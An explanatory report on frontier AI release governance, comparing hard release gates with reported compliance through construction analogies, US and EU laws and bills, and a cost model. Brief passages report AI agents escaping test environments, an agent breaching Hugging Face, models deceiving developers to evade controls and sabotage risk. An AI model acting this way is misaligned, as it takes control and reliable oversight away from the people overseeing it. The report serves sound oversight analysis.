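# Hard Gates and Reported Compliance in AI Release Decisions

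## What separates a hard gate from reported compliance

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), developers test it for severe risks, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Under a hard gate, the developer cannot release the model until it passes a set check, and someone or something can stop the release. Under reported compliance, the developer decides when to release the model and states that it followed its own rules. Both arrangements are older than AI, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from product design and construction.

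### One release, run twice

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Tuesday. Its rules require an outside team to test the safeguards on the final version by making 200 attempts to get its help with an attack on a hospital network. On the Friday before release, the developer changes the model, so the team has to start again. By Monday night the team has made 140 attempts, and none has succeeded.

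Suppose first that there is a gate. The release software does not publish the model until the outside team has entered a signed result, so Tuesday passes without a release. The team finishes on Thursday. If the last 60 attempts also fail, the developer releases the model unchanged on Friday, three days late. If attempt 163 succeeds, the developer repairs the safeguard, the team tests again, and the public never gets the faulty version.

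Now suppose the developer only has to report, and it releases the model on Tuesday. Its system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards) includes the sentence "An outside team tested our safeguards and found no successful attack." The sentence is true, but readers can't tell from it that 60 attempts were still to run. The team still finishes on Thursday. If attempt 163 succeeds, the developer repairs a model that people have been using for two days.

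Both versions have the same rule, test and testers, and the outcomes would also have been the same if the team had finished on Monday with no successful attack. The versions differ only when the release date arrives and the check is unfinished or failed. In this case the test is unfinished, so the gate delays the release. With reporting, the release goes ahead on schedule, and the later consequences depend on the results of the last 60 attempts.

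### Forcing functions

The release software in the first version is what the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, calls a forcing function, a constraint that prevents the next step when an earlier one fails. For example, a car will not start without its key. Norman describes several kinds. An interlock makes people do things in the right order. Opening a microwave oven's door cuts the power at once, and an automatic car will not leave Park until the driver presses the brake. A lockout keeps people away from danger. Gates in American stairwells, for example, stop people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. A lock-in keeps an operation going until the user has dealt with something, as when a program stays open until the user chooses whether to save their work.

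Norman also describes how people defeat forcing functions. Many trains and lawnmowers have a "dead man's switch", which the operator must hold down to keep the machine running. Some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses, or answers to queries. People disable a forcing function that is a nuisance in normal use, so the designer has to keep the nuisance small. Norman admires the stairwell gate because it makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor without annoying them enough to prop it open.

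A gate on an AI release has two parts: a mechanism that requires a signature, and a person who judges whether the model's safeguards are good enough to sign off. The mechanism is only middling protection by the standards of safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual ranking: inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Guards rank below safe design because even well-designed ones can fail or people can get round them, and information ranks last because people may not follow it. By analogy, a gate belongs with the guards, and a published report is closer to information for users.

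### Hold points and witness points

Construction contracts are a closer model for a release decision because a person signs in both cases. *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025), from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, sets two kinds of checkpoint for major projects. At a hold point, the contractor must stop until the client or the client's delegate releases the work. At a witness point, the contractor notifies the client, who may inspect or comment.

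Under the South Australian rules, hold points and witness points differ in what happens when the client doesn't respond. The usual explanation, that work stops at a hold point and may continue at a witness point, is too simple because a client who objects in time at a witness point also stops the work. For documents, the client has ten business days to respond unless the contract sets another period. If the client doesn't respond in that time at a witness point, the contractor may proceed entirely at its own risk. The contractor must keep evidence that the work complied, and the client may still declare the work defective later. At a hold point, the client must answer within the same period, but the contractor has to keep waiting if no answer comes.

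Hold points are expensive, so it matters where they go. Arizona State University's *Witness and Hold Points*, a training page on public construction projects, recommends them where quality is critical and where an inspector should see the work before it becomes inaccessible. MoDOT's *Hold Points*, from Missouri's transport department, places one before any masonry concrete pour so that an inspector can look at the forms and reinforcing bars. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy and run) resembles the pour because the developer cannot take back the copies. The case for a hold point before release is weaker when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can still withdraw the model.

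Under the South Australian rules, the contractor remains liable for a defect even if an inspector missed it at a hold point and the client signed off. Without such a rule, anyone who passed a gate could use the approval to avoid responsibility for defects the inspector missed.

### From a voluntary report to a gate without waiver

Most arrangements between the extremes fall into six types. The table applies each type to the invented developer's situation on Tuesday, with 60 attempts still to run.

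| Arrangement | What the developer needs before release | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Nothing | It releases, and publishes as much or as little about the test as it likes |
| Mandatory report | At most a filed document | It releases, and has a legal duty to describe the test |
| Audited report | At most a filed document | It releases, and an outsider compares its report with the test logs |
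| Advisory review | A finished review | It waits until Thursday, and may then release even if an attack succeeded |
| Gate with waiver | A pass or a waiver | It waits, or a named person signs an exception |
| Gate without waiver | A pass | It waits, and if an attack succeeded it goes on waiting |

The main voluntary document in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. Sixteen companies committed to publishing one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Where reporting is voluntary, a developer can also choose not to report. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR listed six companies that had signed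 the commitment but published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

New legislation requires private periodic reports, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from public documents such as system cards. Only the regulator can read the private reports, so no one else can use them to check a claim.

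In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer followed its rules or whether its claims are true. In March 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a preprint that argues for a licensing scheme and so is not a neutral source, describes AI audits as typically ad hoc, vendor-commissioned and non-binding, and says they "produce reports, not licenses". An audit becomes part of a gate only if someone must see a favorable result before the model can be released.

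Advisory review falls between a hard gate and reported compliance. The developer has to wait for the check to finish, so it bears some of the delay of a gate, but no result can block the release. The developer learns from the result and may be embarrassed if it releases against the advice.

A waiver is a decision to proceed although a required condition has not been met. Norman's save prompt allows one, since the user can still choose to close the program and lose the work. Under the South Australian rules, a contractor with a consistent record may ask to cut the required frequency of testing by up to half. The request is itself a hold point, and the full frequency returns as soon as anyone detects a defect. The client may also release a design with conditions. The counterpart in AI is conditional release, which means release to limited users, for limited uses, or with duties to meet afterwards.

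A gate without waiver is easiest to see as a formula. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a preprint on controlling high-risk AI systems, writes the release rule as a chain of conditions joined by "and". In words:

A system can be released only if the approvers' signature is valid; the approval has not expired; no blocking finding is open; access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are all confirmed; and q_d ≤ β_d for every risk domain d.

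Here q_d is the assessed risk in a domain such as cyberattack, and β_d is the limit for that domain. A single failed condition keeps the model offline, and a material change to the model cancels the approval, so the invented developer's Friday edit would have restarted the approval process. Eslamimehr proves that making any condition worse, or lowering any β_d, cannot turn a refusal into a permission. This follows almost directly from the requirement that every condition hold. The proof does not cover raising β_d, and whoever has the power to raise it can open the gate without asking anyone for a waiver. The scheme is a design, and Eslamimehr does not claim to have put the signing and rollback services it specifies into operation.

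### Five questions, and the word "mandatory"

Five questions are a better guide than an arrangement's name to where it falls between a hard gate and reported compliance: who sets the condition, who checks it, who can stop the release, who can waive the condition, and what happens if the checker misses its deadline.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In contrast, developers set most of the conditions on frontier models and can also change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, though the count does not show whether the conditions became looser or tighter.

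Inspecting work and deciding whether it can proceed are separate jobs. On some South Australian projects, an independent verifier inspects the work and makes a recommendation, and the client then has one business day to release the hold point or explain why not. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but testing a model does not in itself give an organisation power over its release. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can stop work in its own industry by imposing a hold point that only its formal consent will lift. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority", which leaves it unclear who can stop a release.

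What happens at the deadline distinguishes a hold point from an unanswered witness point. If the outside team in the invented case never finishes, a gate that opens after ten days of silence only delays the release by ten days, while a gate that stays shut gives a slow or underfunded checker an unintended veto.

A step is mandatory if skipping it breaks a rule, and blocking if the release cannot happen without it. A report that the law requires after release is mandatory but does not block the release. Conversely, a developer can voluntarily adopt a condition that is blocking on paper. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's commitment not to deploy models above a set level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

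Writers on AI policy often conflate hard gates with reported compliance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades capacity to control AI deployment, scores legally required safeguards separately from "approval, licensing or filing requirements". But it groups filing with approval, although a developer that has filed a form may have no answer to wait for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses "release gate regulation" for a sequence in which companies share their own test results, then third parties run tests, and in time a regulator might decide whether to authorise deployment, which is the only hard gate of the three.

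Even a hard gate controls only the step it blocks, so a gate at public release does not prevent harm that begins earlier. Developers often use their most advanced systems themselves before the public can, which is called internal deployment. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases.

### What "works better" could mean

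Compliance can mean that people carry out the required steps, such as running all 200 attempts. Reported compliance is the developer's own statement that it followed a rule, and observed compliance is what an independent observer, instrument or record shows was done. The two can differ, so a study that counts only reported compliance may be measuring how well organisations fill in forms rather than whether they carried out the steps.

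A second meaning is that less harm happens. This does not follow from the first, because a team can run every attempt on a poor test. A poor test can have many misses, which are dangerous products that pass the check and get formal approval. It can also have false alarms, which are safe products that fail the check.

False alarms, slow checkers and unfinished tests all add to the third measure, delay. People disagree about how much weight delay deserves. In the part of *SAGE* that governs a running model, Eslamimehr first sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk, then compares only the options below it on delay, the burden of review and the refusal of harmless requests. Saving time therefore can't justify going over the ceiling. Someone who thinks that a late release can also cause deaths, as a late medicine can, would weigh delay against catastrophic risk and might accept a looser gate.

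The last measure is whether the records are true. Under a hard gate, staff who need a pass to meet a launch date have a reason to record one. Under reported compliance, a developer that writes its own report has a reason to word it favorably, as the invented developer did. Checking a record against events also requires a rule precise enough that a breach would be clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

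## What laws and bills make an AI release wait for

As of the start of December 2026, no American law written for frontier models requires a developer to get outside approval before release. The states that have legislated require developers to publish documents, and federal testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Most of the stricter proposals before Congress would let an official stop a release, but usually the model could be released unless the official acted first.

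The table shows the answers to the five questions for the main laws and proposals. A dash under "waive" means the developer needs no pass before release, so there is nothing to waive.

| Text and status | Who sets the condition | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Who can waive | If the check is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, within a state outline | The developer; outside audit optional | No regulator | – | Release goes ahead |
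| New York RAISE Act (signed) | The developer, within a state outline | The developer; outside audit optional | No regulator | – | Release goes ahead |
| Illinois SB 315 (approved 2026) | The developer, within a state outline | The developer and a third party | No regulator | – | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act (powers since August 2026) | The act and a code of practice | The developer; the European Commission may evaluate | The Commission can ask for restriction or withdrawal | – | Release goes ahead |
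| US executive order (June 2026) | No condition | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No one | – | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Congress and CAISI | CAISI | No one | – | Release allowed without penalty |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Congress and an agency | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | – | May count as a violation |
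| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft) | Congress | The developer and registered evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | – | Release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Commerce, with defence and intelligence officials | National Security Agency | The government, until the developer follows the agency's recommendations | None reported | Release allowed after 30 days, or 60 if extended |
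| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | The developer, under federal rules | The developer, auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce, by emergency order | – | Release goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security, after an incident | – | Release goes ahead |
| Senate talks (no published text) | Undecided | Commerce could send auditors | The government, subject to a court challenge | Undecided | Undecided |

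Bills that have not passed by January 3 have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump can still veto what they pass. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters presented as a hint that he would not sign new rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

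### What the enacted laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs to June 2026, covers nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and an earlier proposal from Anthropic. All nine ask a developer to write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, reduce those risks and publish the framework, often with redactions. The state laws that have passed don't require any official to agree with the assessment before the developer releases the model.

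The states differ on whether they require outside review. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the provision after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final text, under which developers must only disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, so it is the only one of the three laws that calls for an audited report. SB 53 is already in force. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date New York's act takes effect.

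An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This is good evidence of what legislatures will pass, but it can't show which kind of bill prevents more harm, because the failed bills never took effect.

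European law constrains developers more after release than before it. The AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, and a developer needs no licence to put a general-purpose model on the market. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models, and Article 93 of the act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The European rules are also broader than any of the state laws, since they apply at lower computing thresholds and cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

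The White House briefly considered a hard gate on AI releases. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order so that models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

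The order of June 2 is much less demanding. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, it tells agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can decline and release its model at once. CAISI also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

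### Reviews that run out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require developers of the most capable models to have CAISI evaluate those models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend mitigations, and the developer would publish the findings together with its response. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is a change from OpenAI's position in 2023, when, according to CSIS, the company advocated licensing for powerful models.

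Suppose the invented developer again has 60 of its 200 attempts still to run on Monday night, and that CAISI is the tester, with a deadline on Tuesday. The developer releases on Tuesday. If one of the first 140 attempts had succeeded, the developer could still release on Tuesday, as long as it published the finding and its reply. The review is advisory and has a time limit. Khan (2026) writes that "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory" at this point, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title.

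The blueprint does contain one prohibition, which would require federal agencies to keep a frontier system off government systems and devices if it has not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose evaluation CAISI failed to finish could therefore sell to the public but perhaps not to the government, which gives the developer some reason to help CAISI finish. The condition is weak, though, because a system only has to undergo the evaluation, not get a good result.

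The American AI Security Act comes closer to a hard gate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, and it is now before two House committees. Before releasing a model for the first time or after substantial modifications, a developer would give the National Security Agency access to it and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend this once, by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer favours a government reviewer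 because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

However, the developer may release if the agency misses its deadline. The bill therefore describes what the construction industry calls a witness point, where only a timely objection stops the work. OpenAI's blueprint is weaker, since even a timely objection doesn't stop the release.

Khan thinks the soundness of OpenAI's blueprint depends on this deadline and on whether CAISI has the money to meet it. A review that allows release once time runs out constrains developers least when the reviewer is busiest, and she thinks CAISI could easily be too busy. An earlier House draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year. She expects computing power for tests to be the smaller problem, because running a model costs far less than training one. CAISI would struggle more to compete with industry salaries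 for experts and to set up classified computing. She suggests either matching its funding to the workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it is late. The American AI Security Act includes an extension but still allows release when the extension runs out.

Deadlines can also change what the developer does. A company that hands over access slowly uses up the reviewer's time, unless the review period starts only when the reviewer has everything it needs. But removing the deadline would again let a slow reviewer block a release by not finishing. Drug regulators have worked with deadlines for decades, and their record is better evidence on this trade-off than anything yet available from AI.

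### Powers to stop a model

Another group of proposals leaves the release date to the developer but lets someone else intervene. The best developed is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced on July 23, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. The very largest would also undergo continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations". Nobody would have to accept the transparency report before the developer could release the model.

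The power to stop a model is in a separate section of the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's other lead sponsor, says it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could follow a preliminary determination. The power would therefore cover internal deployment, which a gate at public release does not. But the threshold is high, and its definition is rather circular. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

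*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out that the government would learn about some incidents without being able to use its emergency power. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident, and three of them require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control of a model. The post's author thinks a model that breaks out of its testing environment would qualify. Commerce would hear about the escape, but it could use its emergency power only if it also found an imminent catastrophic risk. People who want to stop models early will see this as a gap, while those worried about arbitrary orders will see it as a sensible limit, since an escape can be serious without threatening a catastrophe.

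The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene after something goes wrong. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not cover such a breach, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and this breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

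Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, handles unfinished checks differently from OpenAI. The framework lists four violations that could trigger a penalty:

1. The developer has not completed and published its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

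Under the third item, releasing with 60 attempts unfinished could count against the invented developer. The release would still go ahead on Tuesday, because Anthropic does not propose that an agency approve each model in advance. The agency could afterwards fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further covered models until it had corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. Enforcement would therefore fall mainly on later models, which could deter a company that releases models every few months but would do little about harm from the model already released. Khan describes the proposal as an aviation-style testing regime under which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail, but the framework presents these powers as options and allows policymakers to begin with a lighter version.

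By November the company had turned its ideas into a draft bill for members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a narrower power. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the framework's fourth category of risk, is not among the grounds. Only Commerce could ask for a block, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it.

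Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that the negotiators were aiming for a similar measure, which would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the blocks in federal court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while the judge decides whether to halt it, whereas if the government could block first, the model could stay off the market while the company argues its case. That difference may decide the outcome when the evidence is unclear.

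The senators were also considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to run their own tests. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main dispute was over who would control the safety tests. The bill's text was not public in mid-September.

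The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further than any of these proposals. It would bar the release of systems that meet its definition of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). During that pause, no test result would allow a developer to release an advanced model, because the government would first have to create the agency.

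### What could happen to the state laws

A federal law could remove existing duties as well as add new ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November 19 outline would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, but the revised text has not yet appeared. Lau and colleagues note a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

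OpenAI wants a single national regime. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that national security testing needs expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. Khan accepts that the federal government has unusual assets but objects to overriding SB 53 before a federal review is working. Congress can override a state law with one sentence of legislation, while CAISI might need years to develop tests and standards. In the meantime, developers could be under neither a working state reporting requirement nor a working federal review.

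Anthropic's framework says that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the measures the framework itself proposes. Anthropic's later draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are consistent only if the draft, with its narrow power to block releases, meets that standard. This matters most in Illinois, which already requires an outside check.

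### Gathering evidence before setting a gate

One careful defence of reporting is that governments don't yet know which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, society may face serious harm without protection. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Because developers hold much of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies verify the developers' claims, and legislators can use the results to write better rules.

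This is a good argument against writing a fixed pass mark into law today. If no one knows which test result separates a safe model from a dangerous one, any number set by statute will miss some dangerous models and block some safe ones, and Congress may take years to correct it. The argument is weaker against a power to stop a model on particular evidence of danger, because that power needs no universal pass mark. Gathering evidence also doesn't require releasing the model, since a compulsory evaluation before release would produce evidence before the public was exposed.

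The "trust but verify" argument also depends on verification, but SB 53 leaves outside audits optional, so a reader may get the developer's account with no independent check. Khan raises the same problem about the federal version of this approach. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would write the framework, write the report and choose what to redact, and an auditor who tests compliance with the framework might not notice that the report left something out. Khan proposes that developers file a full confidential copy with a regulator. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and treats SB 53 as a first step.

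Others think the time for a first step has passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter to the Senate with groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued that companies' voluntary openness will not be enough until Congress adds "binding federal standards". The letter cites the summer's incidents with AI agents and says that companies were not fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If this is right, evidence that companies share only by choice may never settle the dilemma. Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient because AI is advancing so quickly.

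Khan has a more basic objection, which would hold even if every report were honest. OpenAI's blueprint relies on disclosure before harm and liability after it. She thinks this works for most of what the blueprint covers but fails for the worst cases. Awarding damages can't undo a biological attack, and publishing CAISI's warning doesn't stop a developer from releasing the model. The liability is also vague, because the blueprint keeps developers accountable for "severe harms" without setting a standard of care or specifying who could sue.

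Her argument establishes that some risks call for a stop before release, but not that a reviewer would know when to impose one. As she acknowledges, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), and with a poor test, a gate could let a catastrophic model through. Advocates of disclosure and advocates of gates both need better tests, but they disagree about what developers may do while the tests are still poor.

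### The cost to newcomers

Compulsory checks take money and time, so they are hardest on companies with little of either. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a startup meets as it reaches the frontier. Established developers can meet these requirements more easily, so a rule meant to restrain them may protect them from competition. Two of these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote leading proposals, which adds to the concern.

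Release requirements usually exempt small firms. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Most startups would stay far below these thresholds.

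The exemption could miss a small company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Such a threshold would require the small company to pass the gate too. Public funding could help it pay for the evaluations but wouldn't shorten the wait. No gate of this kind is in force for AI, so we can only guess how much one would burden newcomers.

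Incumbents could also shape the test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely on measurements they supply. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, and proposes published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. She also questions the plan for a new market of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with less risk of assessors depending on the companies they assess. Anthropic worries about companies shopping for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

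These problems give little reason to prefer reports to gates, since a developer has even more influence over a report it writes itself. But a captured gate can do a different kind of damage by giving official approval to the industry's own standard and shutting out a competitor whose model fails to meet it.

### The risk of arbitrary power

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block safe ones or punish a company it dislikes. This became a practical concern on June 12, 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the response disproportionate and warned that such an approach could halt all new frontier releases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's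 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter from technology leaders who asked for an end to the ban and wrote that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

The episode supports the fear, but it is hard to use as evidence against a gate because no gate existed. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that ruled out licensing, and no statute set conditions for releasing a model. Officials used a power that Congress had not designed for the purpose. Without a gate, a developer may still be ordered to stop, and it has no list of conditions it could have met to avoid the order.

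Anthropic's framework, published two days before the directive, includes three possible limits on an agency's power. The agency might have to sue. Provisional measures would be available for imminent catastrophes, but they would lapse unless a court upheld them. The agency might be able to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and any developer that objected would have a fast route to a judge. The later draft bill adopts the court route and bars every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model.

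Each limit makes the stop harder to abuse but slower to use. If government experts find a danger that both the developer and its evaluator missed, an agency that may act only on listed violations has no ground to intervene when the developer has filed every document. A judge who requires proof of a foreseeable risk to more than 50 people may have to rule on tests that experts dispute. Under a hard gate, the same doubt would delay the release. Khan wants a stop for catastrophic risks, but still calls avoiding "a single government censor" between a company and its release a legitimate liberal value.

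## What formal models predict

A hard gate delays a release whenever the check raises a doubt, so its value depends on how often the doubt turns out to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. There are almost no past AI cases to count, but simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Economists have studied the complications for more than forty years, mostly in accidents, drugs and mergers.

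### A worked example

In a simple example, developers want to release 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A test catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the 95 safe ones. On average, 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones fail, and a hard gate holds back all 13. Under reported compliance, developers run the same test but decide for themselves what to do about a failure. They have some reason to override it, since nearly three in four of the models that fail are safe. If they hold back 40% of the failures, they hold back an average of 5.2 models.

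| Arrangement | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Reported compliance | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Difference | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Let L be the loss avoided by stopping one dangerous release, and c the loss from delaying one safe release. Compared with reporting, the gate avoids an extra 2.1L in losses from dangerous releases but adds 5.7c in losses from delays. The gate is better when L/c exceeds 5.7/2.1, or about 2.7.

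This threshold doesn't depend on the 40%. If developers hold back a share r of the models that fail, the gate's advantage over reporting is

(1 − r) × (3.5L − 9.5c).

The first factor makes the advantage bigger or smaller but can't turn a gain into a loss. More generally, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly fails, the gate is better when

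L/c > f(1 − p) / (d × p).

Whether blocking does better than reporting therefore depends on the test's accuracy and the share of models that are dangerous. The share of failing models that developers hold back on their own affects only the size of the difference. If L is $100 million and c is $10 million, the gate is worth $153 million more than reporting per 100 models when developers hold back 40% of failures, and $25.5 million more when they hold back 90%.

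The next table shows the example's results with one change at a time. The last three rows assume that a checker is late with 30 of the 100 reviews and that developers who only report still finish their own tests.

| What changes | Dangerous releases the gate stops | Safe releases it delays | Gate is better when L/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| The test catches only 20% of dangerous models | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
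| Only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 0.7 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
| 30 reviews lapse at random, and those models go out | 2.45 | 6.65 | 2.7 |
| 30 reviews lapse, including half of the dangerous models | 1.75 | 6.75 | 8.4 |
| 30 reviews never finish, and the gate stays shut | 3.95 | 35.15 | 12.3 |

Random lapses don't change the threshold, but they halve the gate's advantage. If more than 60% of reviews lapse, the gate stops fewer dangerous models than voluntary restraint does. Lapses probably wouldn't be random, though. A checker is most likely to run out of time on the newest and most complicated models, and if those are also the most dangerous, the threshold rises to 8.4. It rises further if the gate stays shut when a review is unfinished, because the 30 unfinished reviews hold up 28.5 safe models.

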